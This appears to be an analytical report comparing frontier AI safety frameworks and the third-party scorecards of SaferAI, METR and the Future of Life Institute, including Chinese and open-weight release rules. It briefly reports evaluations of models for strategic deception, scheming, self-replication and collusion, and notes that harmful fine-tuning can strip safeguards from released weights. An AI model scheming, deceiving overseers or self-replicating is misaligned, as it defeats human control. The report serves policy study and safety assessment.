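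Neither description mentions theft of a model's weights. Security would have to come under "strengthened mitigations" or "enhanced safeguards", which on their own amount to a general pledge. The framework's section on mitigation is the natural place for more detail, but a reader who knows only a model's zone can't tell what kind of attacker its security should stop. G42's security levels do describe the attacker, though they are vague in other ways.

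The deployment safeguards are more concrete. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0 relies on three tools in the yellow zone:

- Know-your-customer checks, in which the developer verifies who its users are.
- Restrictions on what users can send to the model through an API, the interface that lets other software use it, and on what the model can return.
- Oversight of where and how customers deploy the model.

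The Chinese documents name particular measures. Identity checks, for example, are more specific than the "authorised users" in Naver's 2024 framework. But the descriptions include no success rate, so a developer could comply with either a strict filter or a weak one.

The red zone has a real halt condition, comparable to Microsoft's and Meta's clauses, because "suspension" is a named measure and can apply to development as well as deployment. But the July 2025 wording is "development and/or deployment", so a developer could withhold a red-zone model from customers and continue to train it. The November 2026 wording is weaker still, because it refers to a restriction, which can be much milder than a suspension. It is unclear whether version 2.0 weakened the requirement or Tse and colleagues paraphrased it loosely.

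Tse and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of risk reduction until the risk reaches an acceptable level, at which point work can resume. This is a better condition than the one in OpenAI's halt clause, which requires only specified safeguards, but it has the familiar weakness that nobody has defined "acceptable".

The framework binds Shanghai AI Laboratory at most. A document published by a research institute places no duty on other developers, however specific it is.

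### What the laboratory found

In July 2025 the laboratory used the zones to classify recent frontier models on seven kinds of risk. Chen and colleagues found none in the red zone.

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
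| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models possibly yellow |
| Collusion | Green or yellow, with no model past a red line |

Only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception.

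The persuasion result shows that the zones have little effect without a developer's consent. Most models fell in the yellow zone because they were effective at influencing people, so under the framework they needed strengthened mitigations and controlled deployment. The laboratory could publish that result, but it could not make another company verify its users or restrict its API. If any model's weights were already public, even a willing developer could no longer have controlled its deployment.

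The biological and chemical result is the least settled. Concordia AI ran this part of the evaluation reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment. The zone definitions don't establish whether a model that might be yellow should get yellow-zone safeguards in the meantime. It probably should in biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic. When OpenAI faced similar uncertainty over Astra, it tightened its controls without waiting for proof.

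A second report followed in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), version 1.5 of the laboratory's analysis, reassessed five of the seven risks: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. Several of the tests were new:

- The cyber scenarios were more complex than before.
- For persuasion, researchers tested the risk of newly released language models persuading one another.
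- For AI research and development, they studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools.

The researchers also proposed and tested a series of mitigations, whereas the first report mainly produced a classification. This is useful because a developer that learns its model is yellow needs to know which safeguards work. The researchers call the mitigations "robust" but describe the result as a "preliminary" pathway to secure deployment, and "preliminary" is the safer description to rely on.

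Biological and chemical risks were not among the five. The first report left open whether most models were in the yellow zone, and the second did not revisit the question.

The 2025 results are also a poor guide to current models. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Its first-quarter report had found better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control.

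### The framework that Z.ai helped write

Z.ai is closer to having a framework than it was when the Future of Life Institute reviewed it. It developed the November 2026 companion jointly with Concordia AI, and three Z.ai staff are among the contributors. The companion applies only to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, that are close to the frontier in a dangerous field.

The companion exists because most of the yellow-zone safeguards don't work after an open release. The developer can't verify who uses the model, filter prompts on other people's computers, or withdraw the model. Anthropic's old rule that it would delete weights it couldn't secure would be useless once thousands of people had a copy.

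Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that developers should test the most harmful version anyone could make from the released weights. An ordinary user doesn't need the skill to remove the safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and post the altered model for everybody.

Developers should attack their own model before release, for example by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, and give auditors full access to its weights. Tse and colleagues treat capability tests after this kind of fine-tuning as necessary. This is stricter than xAI's test of the finished model, because a model that refuses nearly every restricted question could stop refusing after brief retraining.

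The three zones then lead to three decisions about release:

- **Green:** the developer may release the weights in full if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for a maliciously altered version. It still has to document the model and monitor its effects through whatever feedback is available.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release. It might admit vetted researchers first, or offer the model through an API while it decides about the weights.
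- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again. If a model turns out to be red after release, only hosting platforms and others downstream can still respond.

The red-zone rule names a measure and a clear trigger, but it covers only release. It also ends with a new evaluation and does not explicitly require a new safeguard, so a developer could suspend a release, test again under more favourable assumptions and go ahead. Amazon's clause is stronger on this point because it requires additional safeguards first.

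The threshold is hard to locate. The companion adds societal resilience to the three factors in version 1.0. Resilience means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. Whether a model is acceptable could therefore depend on whether a country's DNA suppliers check every order. But anyone can download released weights, so a developer should arguably plan for the least prepared country. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" and give no separate test for any factor.

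The documents acknowledge that the available safeguards are weak. Safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, and a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Researchers have also defeated methods that make a model forget dangerous knowledge, by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material before training is one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Even then, a user could supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

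The companion has no measure against theft before release, although a yellow-zone developer may keep the weights private for months while vetted partners try the model. A thief who took the weights during that time would end the staged release early. The closest thing to a control is research on encrypting a model's parameters so that the model runs only with authorisation, which nobody has shown to work at frontier scale.

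Tse and colleagues also recommend less testing for weaker models. A release beyond the closed-source frontier should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only simplified tests. They reason that a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Google uses a similar comparison, and both have the same flaw when every developer relies on them, because small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. The companion at least mentions this problem and recommends that developers periodically review whether the threshold for release should change.

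It describes only one release in detail, Z.ai's own launch of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) compared the model with the leading American ones. Z.ai cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations.

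Until its last step, this release proceeded as a yellow-zone release should. The early stages gave defenders a head start, but publishing the weights ended every restriction at once, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified them. Whether publishing them was reasonable depends on how GLM-5.3 performed after harmful fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues report neither that result nor the model's zone, so the example shows the procedure but not how strict the standard is.

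The companion advises developers, using words such as "recommend" and "should", but contains no pledge by Z.ai, including any to repeat the procedure. Z.ai therefore still has no frontier safety framework as this comparison defines the term. It could meet the definition simply by announcing that it will follow the companion for its own releases.

### The AI Safety Commitments

China's AI Industry Alliance published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, and a revised version followed on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which provides the alliance's secretariat, presented the revision with representatives of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and other institutions. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, includes the full text in Chinese and English. It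 mentions "signatory companies" but names none.

The revised version has seven commitments:

1. Companies set up a safety team under a named leader, define baselines for risk, take "appropriate" measures when they release models openly, and manage risk throughout a model's life.
2. They have specialists red-team each model before releasing or updating it.
3. They protect training data from tampering, and encrypt business data and control access to it.
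4. They monitor the hardware and software that run their systems, carry out regular penetration tests, and prepare a response to security incidents.
5. They disclose their safety practices and each model's capabilities, limitations and risks.
6. They do safety research, study how people might misuse AI in frontier fields, and prevent potential misuse in high-risk scenarios.
7. They cooperate internationally and help to spread the benefits of AI.

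According to IT之家, the revision added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. These additions appear to be the seventh commitment and the second half of the sixth, which would mean the original text mostly covered ordinary corporate safety and security.

Several of the commitments are named measures that an auditor could check, for example by asking for a penetration test report or confirming that a red team had examined the latest update. But these measures don't depend on a capability threshold, and some of them don't address the risks that frontier frameworks cover. The encryption clause protects trade secrets, users' privacy and the documents they upload, but doesn't mention model weights. The testing clause focuses on general reasoning and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, so a company could test all of those areas without testing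 whether its model helps people make weapons.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that the commitments resemble those made by companies elsewhere. But the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, thinks the resemblance is overstated.

Singer is right about the subject matter. The Seoul commitments also include red-teaming, public reporting of capabilities and limitations, and work on society's major challenges, in similar terms. The two texts differ on what happens when a test goes badly. The Chinese commitments have no equivalent of the Seoul text's risk thresholds, published frameworks or promise to stop in extreme cases.

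The nearest equivalent to a threshold is the "baseline" in the first commitment. Baselines are to be "realistic" in the English text and to fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求) in the Chinese, and both versions leave the choice to the company. A baseline could work as a threshold if exceeding it had a consequence, but the text specifies none. The China Media Project's view is therefore more accurate on what a company must do about a dangerous model.

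CAICT intends to work with the signatories to implement the commitments through disclosure and testing. If it published results for each company, readers could see which companies had kept their promises, but a company could pass every check and still have no rule for stopping.

The table uses the same grading scale for the Chinese texts as for the company frameworks. The Shanghai framework's grades cover its zone descriptions and yellow-zone tools.

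| Document | Security controls | Deployment mitigations | Halt condition | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework | General pledge | Named measure: identity checks, API restrictions, oversight | Named measure: suspension in the red zone | At most, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Open-weight companion | No provision for weight theft before release | Named measure: tests after harmful fine-tuning; staged release | Named measure: suspended release | Nobody; it makes recommendations |
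| AI Safety Commitments, 2025 revision | Named measure for data and infrastructure, not specifically for weights | Named measure: red-teaming before release | No provision | Signatories, voluntarily |

### The running example in China

Suppose a Chinese developer had built the model from the running example and wanted to put it into a public chatbot.

If the developer followed the Shanghai framework, it would first decide which biological line the model had crossed. It could run the chatbot with verified users, filters and close oversight if the model had crossed only the yellow line, but it would suspend deployment, development or both if the model had crossed the red line.

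Releasing the weights would be harder to justify because, under the companion, the developer would have to assume that someone would remove the safeguards and share the modified model with novices. In the yellow zone, the developer could offer the model only through an API or only to vetted users, and in the red zone it would postpone the release.

A company that had signed only the AI Safety Commitments would have to red-team the model, inform the public of potential risks and act to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. It could launch the chatbot with a basic filter and argue that this met the duty to prevent misuse. It could also publish the weights, as long as it took whatever measures it considered "appropriate".

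## How SaferAI scored the safeguards in twelve frameworks

SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on METR's December 2025 list. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Naver came eleventh with 10%.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it, and they call this benchmark aspirational. But the developers also scored well below the 54% that a company would have earned by adopting the highest-scoring provision among the twelve frameworks for each criterion. For risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, the median score was 21%, and a company that adopted the best provisions would also have scored 54%.

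### How the study works

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in total. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions about them. They published each score with their reasoning and any relevant quotations from the framework, and suggested improvements.

Scores run from 0% for a topic the framework doesn't mention to 100% for one it covers to the highest possible standard, with steps at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency across companies.

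SaferAI based each score only on the framework itself. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also used research papers and other public documents, which could favour large companies that publish more. The narrower rule is fairer, but a company gets no credit for a safeguard described only in the documentation for a particular model.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, sets out the method behind these criteria. Its central idea is to pair two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model could be, for example by its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of harmful requests they block.

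Each indicator has a threshold. If a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the paired control threshold, or its development must be put on hold.

Both thresholds depend on the developer's risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept. Suppose that 1,000 novices a year try to get weapons help from a model, and that each one who gets it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack. Without safeguards, the developer should expect one attack a year. If it will tolerate only one attack in a hundred years, its safeguards must stop 99% of the attempts to get help. If the next model makes each novice who gets help ten times more likely to carry out an attack, the safeguards must stop 99.9%.

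These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Campos and colleagues' main point that fixing any two of the three quantities determines the third. A developer that can't improve its safeguards beyond 99% has to hold back the more capable model or accept ten times the risk. Campos and colleagues think capability is often the only thing a developer can adjust, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks.

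Linking a test score to a real danger is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest doing this by surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might decide, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete before it could raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Passing that task would then indicate a specific risk, unlike most benchmark scores.

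A control threshold describes what the safeguards must achieve, whatever they consist of. The study scores control thresholds separately from the safeguards themselves, using the four-grade scale for both. G42's descriptions of attackers therefore count toward the score for control thresholds, while Amazon's encryption standards count toward the score for safeguards.

### G42 and Naver beside the US developers

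The table gives five scores for each US, Gulf and Korean company. The last column is the average of those five scores, weighted as in the study. Stelling and colleagues didn't publish this average.

| Developer | Security measures | Deployment measures | Control thresholds for security | Control thresholds for deployment | Commitment to pause | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
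| OpenAI | 40% | 40% | 5% | 43% | 50% | 39% |
| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 39% |
| **G42** | 34% | 30% | 45% | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% | 63% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 25% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 38% | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 30% | 19% | 13% | 5% | 25% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 19% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Magic | 6% | 15% | 25% | 13% | 25% | 15% |
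| **Naver** | 0% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

On each of the five scores, the gap between the highest and lowest US companies is larger than the gap between G42 and Naver. For security measures, the US scores range from 0% for xAI to 74% for Amazon, while G42 and Naver are 34 points apart. G42 matches or beats the US median on all five scores. Naver ties with the lowest US company on every score except deployment measures, where it is five points below Magic.

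Naver does worse in the combined column, where it is 25 points behind G42, about the same as the gap between Anthropic and Magic. Naver is weak on all five scores, whereas most US companies offset a weak score with a stronger one. OpenAI scores 5% for security control thresholds because it doesn't state what level of security would be sufficient, but it gets 40% for the controls it lists. Google scores highest for security thresholds but has the lowest US score for pausing.

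The study includes only one Gulf developer, G42, and one Korean developer, Naver, so these results don't support general claims about developers in either place. The two differ so much that an average "non-US" score would not describe either one accurately.

No company scored more than 40% for deployment measures, while the top score for security was Amazon's 74%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow from established cybersecurity practice, while people who design safeguards for AI products have much less to draw on.

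Almost none of the companies offer evidence in advance that their safeguards would be good enough. Amazon scored highest on this, at 50%, because it uses formal methods (mathematical checks that a system behaves as specified) on some of its security components. For deployment safeguards, no company scored above 25%.

Numerical thresholds for controls are also rare. Google earned 50% for security because it refers to RAND's levels, but a RAND level is a rank, not itself a measurement. Anthropic earned 10% for estimating that its security standard would require 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks, which measures effort rather than how well the model weights are protected.

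### One criterion in full

One criterion is whether each risk threshold has a matching security threshold stated in words. The table shows how Stelling and colleagues applied it to G42, Naver and Amazon.

| Company | Wording they quoted | Score | Their reason | Their suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | It should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could get the weights | 90% | Both capability thresholds require security level 2, which G42 defines clearly | Explain "highly unlikely", who counts as malicious, and what techniques they might use |
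| Amazon | Measures "designed to prevent unauthorized access to model weights" or guardrails | 50% | The goal is clear and applies to each capability threshold | Explain who counts as a "malicious actor" and how much assurance is necessary |
| Naver | "For special use cases, make AI systems available only to authorized users" | 10% | The wording has only a vague connection to any risk threshold | State what the measures must achieve, who is authorised, and which risks they address |

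According to the G42 entry, the company's full framework assigns level 2 on both its security and deployment scales to both of its capability thresholds, a point its public summary leaves open. The framework requires G42 to reach those levels before a model crosses the threshold. In the running example, G42 would therefore need level 2 safeguards in place when the evaluation found that the model could help a novice. It would then have to update its framework with a more advanced threshold and stronger safeguards, for which the framework gives level 3 as an example.

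The order of the three scores is reasonable. G42 specifies the attacker and roughly how secure the weights should be, Amazon specifies only the goal, and Naver's sentence is about who may use a product. But two of the scores look generous. G42's 90% is meant for "comprehensive detail" with attention to edge cases, yet its whole standard depends on the phrase "highly unlikely", and the reviewers had to ask what that means. G42 better fits the description of 75%, which is substantial detail with minor gaps.

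Naver's 10% is generous for a different reason. Limiting a product to authorised users doesn't stop a thief from copying the model's weights from Naver's servers. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 0% for security measures because they found none, and they could have given it 0% here too.

### From criterion scores to a total

G42 got 90% for this criterion and 24% overall. The lower marks come in at each stage of the calculation:

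1. The 90% has equal weight with a 0% for security thresholds stated in numbers, which makes 45% for security thresholds.
2. That 45% joins 25% for deployment thresholds and 0% for thresholds on safeguards against loss of control. With weights of 35%, 35% and 30%, the control indicators come to about 25%.
3. The next stage adds 22% for risk indicators, 25% for explaining why the pairs of thresholds are adequate, and 25% for the commitment to pause. The two kinds of indicator have a weight of 30% each and the other two scores 20% each, so the result is 24%.
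4. G42's 7% for defining its risk tolerance has a weight of 35% and pulls this down to 18%, which is its score for risk analysis.
5. The total is the average of that 18% and G42's other three group scores: 17% for identifying risks, 24% for treating them and 38% for governance.

Each criterion therefore has very little effect on the total score. The criterion for security thresholds stated in words accounts for less than 1% of the total. If G42 had scored 75% instead of 90% on that criterion, its total would have fallen by about 0.1 points.

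The five scores used to compare US, Gulf and Korean companies together make up only about 15% of the total, so a company's total is a poor guide to how specifically it states its safeguards. Amazon scores 18% overall, the same as Microsoft and far behind the leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is level with them on the five scores combined. G42's governance score, which is almost twice the median, raises its total a lot.

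The study's risk-indicator scores for Naver and G42 are higher than its published weights imply. Naver's three scores are 10%, 0% and 0%, with weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, so its combined score should be about 5%, but the study gives 15%. G42's should be 17%, but the study gives 22%. Stelling and colleagues used alternative scoring rules for some criteria, which may explain the discrepancies. The discrepancies add only about half a point to Naver's total and less to G42's.

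### SaferAI's advice to G42

Stelling and colleagues disclose several times that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework. G42 credits SaferAI and METR with helping shape its "governance and risk mitigation strategies".

METR and SaferAI also helped G42 decide which dangers to monitor. G42 first identified biological risks, cybersecurity and autonomous operation in specialised fields, then worked with the two organisations to set priorities based on potential impact and how feasible each capability was to measure. The initial list included biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and G42 might add autonomous operation later.

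SaferAI's advice could have raised G42's score even if the reviewers were fair. SaferAI also wrote the criteria, so a framework drafted with its help was likely to include what SaferAI looked for. For example, G42 got 90% for having a management committee dedicated to risk, and no other company got more than 25%. G42 also had the highest score for external audits.

A more awkward problem is that SaferAI gave G42 credit, on two criteria, for having consulted SaferAI. G42 received 50% for having outsiders validate its risk models, based on its work with METR and SaferAI. It received 25% for justifying which risks it left out, partly because it named the organisations that influenced the decision.

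Those two criteria contribute a little over two points to G42's total. Without them G42 would score 22%, still just ahead of Meta, so they don't explain its third place. Readers can also check SaferAI's judgments one by one against the published quotations. An independent group could settle the matter by scoring G42 again with the same criteria.

### Judgment, quality and practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that careful readers could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Some of their safeguard scores are open to larger disagreements.

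SaferAI gave Microsoft only 10% for its deployment thresholds stated in words, the same score as Meta, which promises to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without defining "moderate". Microsoft defines the medium risk level that its safeguards must maintain, so it arguably deserves a higher score.

xAI's score is harder to understand. It got 0% for numerical deployment thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues write that no company specifies a measurable one. But xAI has a pass mark of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The reviewers may have treated this as a measure of the model's danger rather than of its safeguards. If so, xAI lost most of the credit for it because of a strict reading.

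Stelling and colleagues read Amazon's framework more leniently on security, giving it 90% for defining its measures precisely, based on nearly three pages about its infrastructure. The criterion accepts measures that a company has already implemented, so Amazon didn't have to promise them in response to a threshold. They gave Amazon 25% for its deployment measures, criticising it for listing them without specifying which ones apply at which capability level.

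The study also measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could score well for a capability threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacked the necessary expertise. Naver's framework, for example, got 90% for how often the company planned to evaluate its models, but 0% for explaining how its testers would match the efforts of a real attacker. Those frequent tests would be of little use if they were too weak to reveal what a model can do.

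The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests and limits. A company with strong internal safeguards can also score low because it publishes very little about them. Stelling and colleagues argue that such a score is still informative, because companies are supposed to use their frameworks to tell outsiders what to expect.

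These choices affect the rankings. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Meta only 5% and Google 20%. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two scorecards measure different things. AI Lab Watch covers many safety practices beyond the framework. SaferAI assesses what the frameworks commit companies to do, and it gives Meta credit for explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release.

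### Versions scored and since replaced

Several of the documents have changed since SaferAI scored them:

| Developer | Version scored | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | Replaced in February 2026; now 3.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Replaced by 3.1 in April 2026 |
| Naver | First framework, 2024 | Probably replaced by ASF 2.0 in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Latest finished version, under revision |
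| G42 | February 2025 | No later version known |
| xAI | August 2025 | Unconfirmed |

Two companies, xAI and Google, also revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and some of their scores fell as a result. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to external red-team testing of its safeguards, but the August version dropped that commitment, which lowered xAI's score for outside verification. Google's version 3.0 replaced the names of three governance bodies with "appropriate governance function". The study's summary still praises Google for those three bodies, so it seems to describe the older version there.

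Naver's 10% scores for pausing and in the worked example are probably out of date, because both were based on wording that ASF 2.0 no longer includes.

The change at Anthropic is more important, because its 50% score for pausing depended on a unilateral commitment that it removed in February 2026. If that score fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would drop by only 1.6 points, to about 33%, level with OpenAI. The score for pausing is therefore a better guide than the total to whether a developer has promised to stop.

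## METR's checklist and the Future of Life Institute's grades

METR checks only whether a framework covers a topic, which takes much less judgment than deciding how good each passage is, as SaferAI's reviewers had to do. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades, given by a panel of experts, require more judgment than either.

### Nine elements in twelve policies

For its December 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements in twelve policies. It lists the companies whose policies contain each element and quotes the passages it relied on, but gives no scores.

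| Element | Policies that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
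| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four.

On this count, G42's framework is as complete as any American one. It even covers full capability elicitation, or testing a model to bring out everything it can do. G42's testers will use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and software tools, and may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages.

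METR helped G42 write its framework, so this result has the same weakness as SaferAI's score for G42. The checklist also favours companies that copied three early policies, because METR based its first comparison, in August 2024, on what those policies had in common.

Frameworks with the same total can contain different elements. Naver and NVIDIA both have five, but Naver's include a condition for halting deployment and a schedule for evaluations, while NVIDIA's include weight security and a condition for halting development.

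### What a tick can cover

NVIDIA gets its tick for weight security from one 30-word sentence that promises restricted access and "rigorous security protocols". Amazon gets the same tick for several paragraphs of technical detail, which an auditor could check much more thoroughly than NVIDIA's sentence. Cohere gets one for company-wide controls such as multi-factor authentication and penetration testing, plus a remark that access to unreleased weights is "even more strenuously restricted".

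METR acknowledges that some policies differ substantially despite their common elements, and it quotes them so readers can see how. People who cite METR's counts without the quotations leave out these differences. For example, eleven of the twelve developers address weight security, but readers can learn almost nothing from that count about how well any of them would protect a dangerous model.

Deciding whether an element is present also takes some judgment. METR counts Naver's 2024 framework as having a condition for halting deployment because Naver would deploy a system only if its safeguards had proven effective. But METR doesn't count Magic's very similar rule, which requires safeguards before wide release if the company's evaluations find a dangerous capability.

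The counts describe the policies as of December 2025. Naver's tick for halting deployment would be hard to justify under ASF 2.0, which no longer includes an instruction to withhold anything. Anthropic would have a better chance of keeping its two halting ticks after its 2026 rewrite, because the new policy still sets conditions for pausing, even though they depend on competitors. When a commitment has weakened but not disappeared, a checklist like this can easily fail to show the change.

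### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies as a whole, and their frameworks are only part of the evidence. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts in AI and AI governance then assigned the grades.

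Each expert graded whole domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C came from experts who agreed or from some who gave a B and others who gave a D.

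The Safety Frameworks domain has four indicators: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs its decisions about them. The institute took these indicators from SaferAI and also used evidence SaferAI supplied, although the panel did its own grading. When the same gap appears in both assessments, that is partly because they use the same indicators.

| Company | Safety Frameworks grade | Overall grade |
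|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (US parent company) | C | C |
| Meta (US) | C- | D+ |
| xAI (US) | D | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F |
| Mistral (Europe) | F | F |

G42 and Naver are not among the nine companies, so the index offers no direct evidence on the Gulf or Korean frameworks. It also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic. The institute chose companies based on their models' April 2026 rankings on the public leaderboard Arena, their continued investment in frontier models, and their region, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

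One of the institute's main findings is that inadequate safety is a global rather than a regional problem. The three failing overall grades went to one company each in the US, China and Europe.

The grades for frameworks alone do divide by region. All five American companies have published a framework, and they got better grades than the other four companies, which have not published one. xAI fails overall because of its Fs for current harms, existential safety and governance. Its D for frameworks is one of its two best grades.

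### What the panel rewarded

On the panel's scale, a B means a robust framework with minor gaps, and a C means a basic one that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, citing its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and provisions for outside review. They graded version 3.2, from April 2026, so Anthropic came first even after it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

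Google earned credit for matching its capability levels to RAND's security levels, although these are only outcome statements in Google's framework.

The verdict on xAI is the most surprising, because xAI is the only one of these companies with numerical pass marks for its safeguards. The panel called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". One reason is that xAI doesn't specify who decides on deployment and has no advisory, audit or oversight body. Another is that the framework says the expected benefits of deploying a model may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. xAI could cite this to justify releasing a model that had missed a pass mark. The institute treated the August 2025 version as xAI's current framework, so the pass marks and this exception were probably still in force in June 2026.

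Reviewers also complained that companies rarely state thresholds as numbers. Most of the numbers in the appendix define the harm a company wants to prevent:

- OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- xAI's figures for a catastrophic event are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.
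- Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a compliance document that it publishes alongside its main policy.

These figures help to establish which risks a framework covers, but they don't tell an engineer how often a filter may fail.

The index provides little information on security controls. The institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it, so its panel could judge companies' security promises but not the controls they had built.

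### What reviewers saw on the Chinese companies

Risk Treatment is the indicator closest to the safeguards compared here. It covers control of access to models, deployment safeguards, evidence that they work, and monitoring. The reviewers saw a summary of each American company's framework. For Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, they saw one shared column, which began with a statement that none of the three had a public framework.

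The rest of the column quoted the clauses on open-source releases, data protection and monitoring from China's AI Safety Commitments. The published text of the commitments names no signatories, but the Future of Life Institute reports that all three companies have signed them. Reviewers were warned in a note that these commitments were "just for reference".

The reviewers also got a short account of Chinese rules on treating risks, which listed no binding national or local instrument. A voluntary standard calls for organisations to write risk-treatment plans with responsibilities, timelines and priorities. The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 suggests strict control and full traceability, so that nobody can exploit advanced AI to develop or deploy large-scale lethal weapons.

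According to the panel's scale, a company with "no credible framework" should get an F. The institute gives three reasons why some did better:

- They had signed safety commitments, which earned some credit even though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".
- Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have dedicated safety teams.
- The Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment in which they work.

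Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- while DeepSeek got an F. Only their safety teams account for the difference, because DeepSeek signed the same commitments and works under the same national rules. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments and also failed.

Z.ai told the institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff working on areas such as jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. When its own employees use its models, Z.ai logs every input and output, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, and monitors suspicious outputs live. These measures are as specific as much of what American companies publish. But Z.ai disclosed them in a survey, so it could cut the 30-day minimum to three days without breaking a published commitment.

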